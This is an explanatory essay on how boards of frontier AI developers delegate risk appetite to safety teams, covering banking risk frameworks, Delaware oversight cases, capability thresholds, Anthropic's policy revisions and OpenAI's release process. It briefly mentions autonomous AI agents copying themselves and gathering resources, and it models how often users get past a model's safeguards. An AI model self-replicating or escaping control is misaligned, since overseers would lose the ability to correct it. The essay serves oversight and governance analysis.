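# How boards hold AI developers' safety teams accountable for delegated risk appetites

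## What a board delegates to a safety team, and what it must still watch

In corporate governance, risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk that a board is willing to let the company take in pursuit of its aims. The board sets it, and executives and specialist staff have to keep the company within it. At the companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, much of that work falls to safety teams, which measure or reduce the danger the models pose. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) lists some of the dangers that worry researchers. A model might give instructions for acquiring biological weapons, or find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, and autonomous AI agents might at some point copy themselves and gather resources.

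A board that delegates this work to a safety team is still responsible for the result, so it needs a way to tell whether the team is doing its job. Companies in older industries use tools such as limits, indicators, regular reports and audits for this, and AI developers can borrow them.

### Boards and managers

In a typical company, shareholders elect the directors. The directors appoint the chief executive, approve the strategy and oversee its results. Management, meaning the chief executive and everyone below, runs the business day to day.

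The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) is the professional body for auditors who work inside organisations. According to its guide for boards and auditors, *The Three Lines Model*, directors commonly meet a few times a year while doing other jobs, so they cannot see first-hand everything managers do. Owners are two steps removed from events, because they rely on a board that itself relies on managers. Overseeing AI also takes technical expertise. Schuett calls the risks of frontier models inherently difficult to assess, and few directors could run the tests themselves.

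The board still keeps some duties. According to the IIA, it determines the risk appetite, oversees how management handles risk, and sets up an internal audit unit that reports to the board. It also gives management the resources to do what the board asks, which matters when judging anyone's performance.

### Capacity, appetite, limit and mandate

The most careful definitions come from banking. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, set out common terms for banks and their supervisors in its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013). An imaginary delivery firm with sixty vans can show how these terms relate to each other.

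The firm's *risk capacity* is the most risk it could bear before it fails or breaks its obligations. For example, it might be able to absorb $2 million of accident costs in a year before defaulting on its loans. The Financial Stability Board counts expertise, technical systems and duties to customers as well as money, so if nobody at the firm knows how to inspect brakes, its capacity is lower than its finances alone would allow.

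*Risk appetite* falls within capacity. The directors might accept $500,000 of accident costs a year for the sake of next-day delivery, but refuse any accident that results from skipped maintenance. Both the sum and the refusal are part of the appetite. The gap between $500,000 and the firm's $2 million capacity gives it room to discover a misjudgment.

A driver can't act on a figure for the whole company, so executives turn the appetite into *limits*, which are measurable bounds that a named person or team must keep to. One limit might be that no van goes more than 10,000 miles between brake inspections, with each depot's manager answerable for that depot's vans.

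The *mandate* of the firm's fleet-safety team is what the team has to achieve, together with the authority, staff and access it gets to do so. The team might have to keep every depot within the inspection limit, with two inspectors and full access to mileage records. If it also needs the depot manager's consent to take a van off the road, its mandate is weaker than its name implies. Directors who find that vans ran with worn brakes should ask about that requirement before they blame the inspectors. An AI safety team likewise needs computing power and access to the models, and a board that never checked whether the team had them has little basis for saying the team failed.

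### The three lines model

The IIA's 2020 position paper revised the "three lines of defense", a scheme that had been in circulation for about twenty years. Both versions separate the people who manage a risk from those who challenge them and those who audit the whole arrangement.

The first line is the people who make and sell the product. Their decisions create the risk and, like the depot managers, they remain responsible for managing it. They tell the board what they planned, what happened, what they expect and what risks are involved.

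The second line consists of specialists who provide expertise, monitor the first line and challenge its decisions. It includes the fleet-safety team and, in banks, the chief risk officer and the compliance department. These specialists give the board analysis of whether the company's risk management is adequate and effective.

Internal audit, the third line, tests everyone else's work and gives the board a judgement that does not come from management. To protect that judgement, the IIA wants the board to hire and fire the chief auditor, approve the audit plan and its budget, and meet the auditor without managers in the room. The auditor has to tell the board about any interference. External auditors and other outside reviewers can add another check.

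These lines are roles, and one team may hold several. The IIA says people in second-line roles are never fully independent of management, even when their leader reports directly to the board, because their advice and challenge feed into management's decisions. The IIA's guide describes staff who go further and set the limits or design the controls as "in the kitchen making sausages". An AI safety team that both tests a model for dangerous abilities and builds the safeguards is in much the same position, though developers divide these jobs in different ways.

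Schuett reports that most listed companies have adopted the three lines model and that it is especially popular in finance. Adoption is weak evidence that it works. The IIA itself collected complaints about the older version, including that the word "lines" suggested silos and that the diagram showed the board floating above the organisation. Schuett acknowledges the critics but still agrees with Davies and Zhivitskaya, two scholars of financial regulation, that it is the most carefully articulated risk management system so far. Its main use for a board is modest, which is to help directors notice when all their information about a risk comes from people with a stake in how that risk looks.

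### Judging people by their own reports

That situation is the normal one. Directors learn about a risk mostly from the people whose handling of it they have to judge.

The problem is manageable at the delivery firm. The fleet-safety team may exaggerate its inspection record, but the directors can check it against collisions, insurance claims and customer complaints. They have far less independent evidence about the worst dangers of AI. A year without a catastrophe might mean that the safeguards held, that nobody tried to get past them, or that the model was never dangerous. Schuett points out that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected. When a safety team reports that a model falls below some threshold of danger, the result depends on both how dangerous the model is and how well the team tested it, and the directors cannot separate the two without an independent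 check. Even an honest team will report a low risk if its test is too weak to detect the danger.

Executives with a launch date to meet may also soften the safety team's findings if those findings reach the board only through them. This is partly why the IIA accepts a chief risk officer or chief compliance officer reporting directly to the board, and why some regulators require it.

More broadly, the IIA says that asking managers gives a board some confidence, but that the board ultimately needs independent validation. The IIA represents internal auditors, and its stated aim is to make them "indispensable to governance", so its view calls for some caution, but the reasoning is sound. Schuett comes to a similar view of AI developers, arguing that internal auditors could give the board a more accurate picture of the current level of risk and of the company's risk practices. He adds that senior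 managers can capture an audit unit, and that auditors only help if they can recognise ineffective practices.

### The legal minimum in Delaware

The law requires boards to do fairly little of this monitoring. Many large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are Delaware corporations, and Delaware's judges developed the directors' duty of oversight in a line of cases named after *Caremark*, a 1996 decision of the state's Court of Chancery.

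The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) restates the test from *Caremark* and from *Stone v. Ritter*, the Supreme Court's own decision of 2006. Directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee the company. They breach their duty of loyalty in either of two situations:

- they completely fail to set up any system of reporting or controls;
- they have such a system but consciously fail to monitor it, and so keep themselves from learning of problems that need their attention.

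Both require bad faith, the state of mind of a disloyal director. Carelessness is not enough.

These cases are usually derivative suits, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf. Much depends on the motion to dismiss, when the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a breach. The Blue Bell and Boeing rulings both came at this stage, so the oversight failures they describe were credibly alleged by shareholders but had not been proven at trial.

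*Marchand* concerned Blue Bell Creameries, a company that made ice cream and little else. In early 2015 it had an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, that killed three people. According to the complaint, inspectors had repeatedly found fault with its plants since 2009, and the company's own samples tested positive for listeria five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. Managers knew about the problems, but the board's minutes for 2014 contain no report of the tests. The minutes do record a manager telling the directors in September that a recent sanitation audit "went well". The directors first discussed listeria two days after the company began to recall products.

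The Supreme Court held that these facts, if true, supported a claim. The board had no food safety committee, no rule requiring managers to report to it on food safety, and no set times to discuss the subject. The directors answered that Blue Bell had safety manuals, commissioned audits and passed through government inspections, and that managers regularly briefed them on operations. The court said this showed at best that managers were following standard rules, and did not suggest that the board had any way to monitor safety itself. By the same reasoning, a published safety policy and a busy testing team would not show that an AI developer's board had arranged to hear the test results.

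It is unclear how far the comparison applies. The court referred to a company's "central compliance risks", and detailed laws govern food safety. Many of the dangers that AI safety teams study are not regulated in such detail, at least not yet, and the ice cream case does not settle whether the duty covers them.

The allegations against Boeing's board covered both kinds of failure. Two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. According to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), the judge found that the plaintiffs had sufficiently alleged that the board had no mechanism for overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored warnings between the two crashes. She let most of the case against the directors proceed but dismissed the claims against Boeing's executive officers,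 according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*.

Officers owe the duty of oversight too, as the Delaware Court of Chancery held in January 2023 in a suit against McDonald's. The law firm Goodwin (2023) describes the ruling as the first in Delaware to say so expressly. The suit alleged that David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, consciously ignored signs of endemic sexual harassment (Millard, Frank and colleagues, *Court of Chancery Declines to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Derivative Claims*). The court's opinion, *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), bases the duty partly on the board's reliance on the officers who manage the company day to day for timely information. According to LexPlug's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation Case Brief*, an officer must try in good faith to set up information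 systems within his or her own area, and must deal with warning signs or report them upward. A head of AI safety who ranks as a corporate officer would presumably owe the same duty. Liability again requires bad faith. The court dismissed the suit on March 1, 2023 (Simpson Thacher, *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds*, 2023).

The judge in *Caremark* called a claim that directors failed in their oversight "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". The Delaware Supreme Court explained in *Marchand* that shareholders usually lose because they have to concede that the board had some oversight in place, such as a relevant committee, a regular report or an outside monitor. In *Stone*, the company had paid $50 million in fines over its employees' failure to comply with a banking law, but its directors won because they had set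 up procedures and received periodic reports. A suit against General Motors' directors failed, although customers had died, because the shareholders were essentially complaining that the reporting system should have been better. In *Desimone v. Barrows* (2007), managers had deliberately hidden the backdating of stock options from the audit committee, and that claim also failed. Directors have wide discretion over the design of their oversight system, and the court said in *Marchand* that it was not examining how effective a board's system had been.

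Boeing's later history shows how much discretion this leaves a board. The settlement of the first shareholder suit included governance reforms and a $237.5 million payment to Boeing. The company created a board committee for aerospace safety, staffed it with independent directors who had relevant expertise, and gave it a schedule of reports. Then, on January 5, 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet. Shareholders sued again, and on August 13, 2026, the judge who had allowed the first case to proceed dismissed the second. The law firm Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) attributes her decision to robust reporting combined with the board's business judgement about how to respond.

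The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026) describes the safety reporting that Boeing's board received. The safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the full board discussed airplane safety at every meeting. Directors read about supplier defects, debris left inside aircraft, lost tools and repairs to faulty work. Nobody seems to have disputed that poor manufacturing caused the blowout, yet the judge observed that much of the reporting had nothing to do with its causes. This helped the directors in court, because such reports could not have put them on notice. It is much less reassuring for a board that wants to know whether its safety staff are watching the right things.

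## How a board turns acceptable risk into limits

Before a board can ask for reports on the right dangers, it has to decide which dangers matter and how much of each it will accept. Banks record that decision in a *risk appetite statement*, a written account of the risks the bank will take or avoid, and then derive limits from it.

### From an appetite statement to limits

The Financial Stability Board wrote its principles after finding, in 2011, that effective systems of this kind had not yet spread widely among banks.

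A bank's chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer work out how much risk suits its strategy and fits within its capacity, and the chief risk officer takes the result to the board for approval. The three officers then divide the total among the business units as limits. The head of each unit has to keep within its limits, and the chief risk officer monitors those limits separately. The board regularly compares the risk the bank is running with what it approved.

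Under this arrangement, directors depend on a draft written by the people it will constrain. At some banks, management approved the statement and the board only "received" or "noted" it. The Financial Stability Board observed that directors who approved the statement themselves tended to understand it better, and it advises supervisors to check board minutes for signs of rubber-stamping. An AI developer's board may have a harder time, because the safety team is often the only group that knows enough to draft the thresholds its own work will later be measured against.

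A statement is usable if someone can tell from it whether the company has gone too far. "We take safety seriously" fails that test. The Financial Stability Board asks for, among other things:

- a maximum for each important risk and for all of them together;
- figures that executives can divide among units and add up again;
- for risks that resist measurement, a written reason for taking or avoiding them and some boundary that staff can monitor;
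- the assumptions behind the business plan at the time of approval;
- tests of which events could push the company outside its appetite.

The limits for each part of a company have to add up to the total set by the board. The delivery firm's executives, for example, might divide its $500,000 a year for accident costs into $300,000 for the city depots and $200,000 for the rural ones. A city manager who wants another $50,000 then has to get it from the rural depots or persuade the board to raise the total. Without a total, each manager could argue for a little more and nobody would have to refuse.

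Limits should be specific, measurable and simple, and few enough for staff to monitor. Executives also have to allow for risks that occur together. An icy morning causes accidents at every depot at once, so the firm as a whole can be unsafe even if each depot looks safe on its own. The Financial Stability Board also warns against basing limits strictly on comparisons with competitors or defaulting to whatever the regulator allows.

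Most of this applies to AI developers, but they need a different unit of measurement. Banks express their risk appetite in earnings, capital and similar quantities because the main danger is that the bank runs out of money. If an AI model helped someone kill thousands of people, the damage would far exceed anything its developer could pay. Directors could learn almost nothing from the developer's financial capacity about how much of that danger to accept, so they need a measure of harm to other people.

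### Why developers use capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two ways to set limits on risk. A *risk threshold* caps the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a company might limit how many percentage points a new model can add to the chance of a cyberattack that does a given amount of damage. A *capability threshold* specifies an ability that requires the company to add safeguards once a model has it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a capability threshold for systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons.

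Developers mostly use capability thresholds because they can test for capabilities. A safety team can give a model a set of biology problems and score the answers, but nobody can observe the yearly probability of a catastrophe. Koessler and colleagues point out that there are few past incidents to count and that researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence on who might misuse them.

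The drawback of basing thresholds on a model's abilities is that the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. According to Koessler and colleagues, developers in 2024 mostly considered whether a capability could cause great harm and gave little attention to how likely that was. This can make a threshold needlessly strict, and it leaves a board unable to say how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place.

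A company's capability thresholds in different fields may also imply very different appetites for risk. The company could require heavy safeguards against a one-in-a-million danger in biology but light ones against a one-in-a-thousand danger in cybersecurity. Its directors might never notice, because neither threshold includes a probability.

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues wrote in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) that no AI developer had explicitly stated how much risk it would tolerate. They argued that every developer still tolerated some risk, but that only its choice of safeguards revealed how much, and most outsiders could not work out the amount from those safeguards.

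### Deriving thresholds from tolerated harm

Both papers recommend that companies decide how much harm they will tolerate and then derive something testable from that decision. Koessler and colleagues propose that a company first set a risk threshold and then build *risk models*, which trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm. The company uses these to find the capability at which the risk would pass the threshold without added safeguards. That capability becomes the capability threshold, and the company bases everyday decisions mainly on it.

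Campos and colleagues start from a *risk tolerance*, which they define as the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. This is broader than one board's appetite. Ideally, the tolerance combines a probability with an amount of damage. Where the damage is hard to quantify, a company can describe a scenario and cap its probability, for instance at a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

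The company then sets thresholds in pairs. One is for a key risk indicator, usually a measurement of what the model can do, and the other is for a key control indicator, a measurement of how well the safeguards work. In one made-up example, once a model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, the company must maintain a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%.

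Fixing any two of the risk tolerance, the model's capability and the safeguards determines the third. Campos and colleagues observe that developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks, so in practice they can adjust only the model's capability. If the safeguards fall short, they want development to stop until the company improves them. Koessler and colleagues are more cautious about letting a risk estimate decide whether development stops. For now, they want crossing a risk threshold to require milder steps, such as notifying the board or running more thorough tests. They would give thresholds more weight as risk estimates become more reliable.

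A tolerance can also serve as a budget to divide among different dangers. Koessler and colleagues give the example of US rocket launches, which used to have separate caps of 30 in a million each for the risks from debris, toxic release and blast. The industry later switched to a single cap of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total hardly changed, but a launch company could now accept more of one danger if it reduced another.

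The European Union's guidance on AI includes a weaker form of this. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign commit to specify *acceptance criteria*, the conditions under which they will treat a large-scale risk as acceptable, and to judge their models against these criteria when deciding whether to keep developing, selling or using them. The criteria give a board something definite to approve, but each company sets its own, so two signatories may accept quite different amounts of risk.

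### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A board tolerates a 0.1% chance per year that its company's models cause a catastrophe. It assigns 0.04% to biological misuse and leaves 0.06% for all other causes.

The safety team expects 20 serious attempts a year to get help with a biological weapon. An attempt might get past the model's safeguards, which is called a *bypass*. Even then the person still has to obtain materials, make the weapon and release it, and the team puts the chance that a bypass ends in catastrophe at 0.2%. The yearly risk is roughly the number of attempts, times the share that get through, times that 0.2%. To stay within the board's 0.04%, the share that get through may not exceed

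0.0004 / (20 × 0.002) = 0.01, or 1%.

At that rate, someone would get past the safeguards about once in five years, and a catastrophe would follow about once in 2,500 years. The board now has a limit it can hold the safety team to, provided the team can run enough tests to tell a 1% bypass rate from, say, a 3% one.

However, the number of attempts and the chance of catastrophe are both estimates, and either could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

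| Attempts per year | Chance that a bypass ends in catastrophe | Highest acceptable bypass rate | Yearly risk if the bypass rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2% | 1% | 0.04% |
| 200 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 200 | 2% | 0.01% | about 4% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 10% | 0.004% |

Suppose there are actually 200 attempts a year. The safety team can meet its 1% limit exactly, and every report to the board will show that it did, while the company runs ten times the biological risk the directors approved and four times the total they approved for all dangers. Overestimating attempts tenfold is less alarming, but the company would pay for safeguards ten times stricter than it needs and probably turn away legitimate biologists.

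The result also depends on the definition of an attempt, which the calculation takes to be one person's whole effort. If the team instead measures how often a single try gets through, a 1% rate gives someone who makes 100 independent tries a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The yearly risk would then be about 2.5%, or 25 times the board's entire tolerance.

The limit also goes out of date. A more capable model might give better help to whoever gets past the safeguards, raising the chance of catastrophe from 0.2% to 1%. The acceptable bypass rate would then drop from 1% to 0.2%, even though the board's appetite hadn't changed. Directors should therefore see the estimates next to the limit, along with who made them and when. A director who sees only a limit of 1% and a result of 0.8% can't tell whether the company is within its appetite.

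### Whether the numbers are worth having

This sensitivity to guesses is the main argument against numerical tolerances, and Koessler and colleagues concede it. They also list three other objections. A company that may not release a model above a certain risk has a motive to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty lets it do so while looking rigorous. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, so nobody can foresee all its uses. Whoever sets the tolerances must also make uncomfortable judgements about the value of a life and how cautious to be when the evidence is thin.

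In favour of numbers, they argue that when a finished model is waiting for release, a company that had to decide in advance what risk it will accept finds it harder to conclude that whatever risk it has found is fine. Numbers also put different dangers in the same units, so a company can spend its safety budget where it reduces harm most. A cap on harm leaves engineers free to find better safeguards, whereas a rule that names particular safeguards may lock in poor ones. Campos and colleagues add that without a defined tolerance, risk can keep rising as models improve and safeguards fall further behind.

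The objections are much stronger against letting a number settle a decision automatically than against writing one down. Directors who decline to name a figure still accept some level of risk each time the company releases a model. If a safety team chose a 1% limit by instinct, it would depend on the same two guesses, but nobody could check them. The incentive to underestimate is a real problem, but a company can reduce it by splitting up the work. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate stages of a biological attack, such as acquiring the material and releasing the weapon, so that no single person determines the result. They also suggest using outside assessors.

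A single cap also gives a team no reason to reduce risk below the cap. Many industries therefore use two thresholds. Above the higher one, the risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits. Between the two, the company must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth, a standard known as "as low as reasonably practicable". Critics call this standard vague, as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge, but it is useful for an AI developer because the duty to reduce risk doesn't depend on the risk estimate being exactly right.

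### How Anthropic changed its commitments

A board can also change its appetite, and Anthropic's policy is a well-documented case. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the policy's first version, from September 2023. That version matched capability levels with required safeguards, called AI Safety Levels or ASLs, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The policy did not state a tolerated probability of harm, but the pledge worked as a limit because it meant that the capabilities of the company's models should not exceed what its safeguards could handle.

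Anthropic also promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy then in force did not publicly define ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was nearing those thresholds, and that these were missing.

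The changelog in Anthropic's policy shows that the company had formally withdrawn the promise on March 31, 2025, on the grounds that capability thresholds don't fall naturally into discrete levels. Anthropic therefore changed the rule less than two months before releasing the model. On May 14 it also dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security protect the model against sophisticated insiders. It explained that the biological danger came from large numbers of users having access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from someone bypassing the safeguards than from theft.

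Both explanations may be sound. A company knows most about a limit when it is about to reach it, so some revisions will come late. But that is also when the limit becomes a burden, so a board that receives such a proposal has reason to ask whether management would have made it with no release approaching. The policy required Anthropic's board to approve changes. Obsolete asked what a commitment means if the company can walk it back without public scrutiny.

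Anthropic went much further in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, and dropped the pledge to pause. It now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever other companies do from a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry and "cannot commit to following" alone. It still promises to delay development, if necessary, in two situations involving models powerful enough to speed up research dramatically:

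- Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

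In version 3.1 (April 2026), Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it chooses. It already had that freedom, and the clarification does not give a safety team a rule to invoke.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that catastrophic risk depends on all developers together. It argues that if one company stopped while less careful ones went on, those companies would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic (2026) also said in its announcement that the capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high. Anthropic added that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for more capable models. It cited a report by the research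 organisation RAND on protecting models from theft, which described the highest level of security as "currently not possible". The company said it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

The press put more weight on competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some conclude no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. He also asks why anyone else should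 make such a commitment if Anthropic cannot.

The new policy is in tension with the banking advice against basing limits strictly on competitors. Anthropic can fairly reply that a bank's caution protects the bank even if its rivals are reckless, whereas one AI developer's pause may do little if the others continue. But this argument depends on two claims that directors will struggle to check: that rivals would not slow down in response, and that Anthropic is more careful than they are. Every developer can make the same claims about its rivals. Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that if companies measure their own risk against what they expect competitors to do, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Version 3.0 provides some protection against this by committing Anthropic to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, and to get its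 board's explicit approval when the comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed.

The change also affects what a board can demand of a safety team. Under the old pledge, a director could ask whether the required safeguards were in place and expect the company to stop if they were not. However, ambiguous thresholds often made it hard to tell which safeguards were required. Under the new policy, a team can fall short of what Anthropic recommends for the industry without breaking any limit.

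Other boards can learn from this to record their assumptions. Anthropic says it had hoped that by the time models reached the higher levels, the world would see the dangers and governments would help coordinate safeguards. Under the Financial Stability Board's principles, the appetite statement would list that hope as an assumption. Directors could then revisit the pledge as soon as the assumption began to fail, instead of waiting until the pledge became burdensome to keep.

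### Who should set the appetite

A bank's shareholders bear much of the loss when its board accepts too much risk, but most victims of an AI catastrophe would have had no say in the decision and no share in the profits. Koessler and colleagues therefore think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds, and Campos and colleagues want regulators to do so through democratic processes. They point to aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than manufacturers, set the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures at less than one in a billion flight hours. Anthropic itself writes that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers.

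Another, more practical reason is that neither the company nor a government could calculate the limit well alone. In the worked example, the company is well placed to measure how often people get past its safeguards, but a government with an intelligence service probably knows more about how many people are trying to build biological weapons.

Regulators, however, would need a great deal of expertise to check a company's estimates, and might have to produce their own. They would also have to weigh the harms against benefits that are hard to value. Shipping regulators have used company revenue as a measure of benefit, but Koessler and colleagues note that revenue may miss many of the benefits of AI, such as basic scientific advances. These difficulties are reasons for regulators to start with rough ceilings and refine them, but they do not give a company's directors a better claim to decide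 how much danger the public should bear. Under a public ceiling, a board could still choose a lower appetite and would have to divide its appetite into limits, much as a bank's board does within the capital rules.

Where no public ceiling exists, Campos and colleagues ask developers to state their tolerance openly, consult the public and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. The board in the worked example would have to justify its 0.1% tolerance. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of several industries and countries in which the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion. British authorities treat one in 10,000 as unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances. These figures cover particular activities and sites, so the comparison is rough, but if "catastrophe" means at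 least 1,000 deaths, the board's 0.1% is ten times the level the British authorities reject.

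## Who holds delegated authority at AI developers

A limit restrains a company only if someone has the authority to apply it to a particular model. At OpenAI and Anthropic, safety staff, executives and directors share that authority, but the two companies give their directors quite different powers.

### How OpenAI decides on a release

Since October 2025, OpenAI has consisted of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a company the nonprofit controls, OpenAI Group PBC, which develops and sells the models. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, has a stated public purpose as well as shareholders.

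OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), is its published policy linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, with two capability thresholds for each. A model with "High" capability makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI commits not to release it without adequate safeguards. A model with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of danger, so OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it.

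A proposed release goes through these steps:

1. Safety staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests. They compare the scores with levels they set in advance and send a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff from different parts of the company.
2. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the evidence is unclear, it can ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts.
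3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more tests of the safeguards, or finds them inadequate and proposes changes.
5. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, approves or rejects the recommendation.
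6. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

The Safety Advisory Group can't stop a release by itself. It promises to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which is sensible for a business but gives the group a reason to ask for less. The same group approves the account of how a model might cause harm, judges whether the model is dangerous and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. If it overlooks a danger at the start, no later step is designed to catch the mistake. The group may consult independent experts but doesn't have to.

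OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that OpenAI announces it, and that OpenAI stays more protective than the other developer. The clause allowing this doesn't name anyone who has to approve the change.

### The committee that can stop OpenAI

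The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's restructuring because they supervise charities, and they obtained conditions on it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) places the Safety and Security Committee under the nonprofit. A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is below the framework's thresholds for restricting it.

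The power to refuse a release is important because thresholds are crude. If a model is reported to fall just short of "High", directors can still refuse to release it if they distrust the tests. They also have unusual freedom to put safety before profit, because on safety and security the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests.

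The committee's chair can't be a director of the company, but he may attend all its board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors get. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, would remain chair.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised the restructuring, quotes Kolter's testimony from the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had led to delays on many other occasions. He said that nobody had pushed back. This is good evidence that the committee does more than receive reports. Without knowing which models it delayed, or for how long, it is harder to tell whether the company would accept a very expensive refusal.

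The coalition also notes that OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders don't know which decisions count as "safety and security". It adds that the committee's members are part-time directors, and it found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Under the agreement with California, however, the company must give the nonprofit the staff and access to models that it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree, the nonprofit's board decides, so it can demand analysts for the committee.

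Another weakness was that every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so directors who had approved a plan at the company would judge it again at the nonprofit. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit had a year to reach at least two directors who were not on the company's board, including the committee's chair. The coalition complained in September 2026 that OpenAI had not yet named the second.

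Paul Christiano's appointment that month appears to meet the condition. TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026) reports that he joined the nonprofit's board and its safety committee, and attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer. California's version refers to a "current" director of the nonprofit, so on a strict reading someone who joined afterwards might not count.

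Unlike most directors, Christiano can judge technical evidence himself. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he helped pioneer a method of training models on human feedback, and he later founded the Alignment Research Center and advised the US government's centre for AI standards. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He gave subjective estimates of that risk of 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. These estimates aren't specific to OpenAI, but they are far above the 0.1% a year that the imaginary board in the worked example tolerated. The Preparedness Framework's standard is that staff "sufficiently minimize" severe risks, but it gives no figure, so Christiano and the executives could agree on the evidence about a model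 and still disagree about whether the model meets the standard.

### When the framework has no standard to apply

This arrangement faced a test in 2026 with OpenAI's model Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) said on August 7 that the company could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. On September 1, *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

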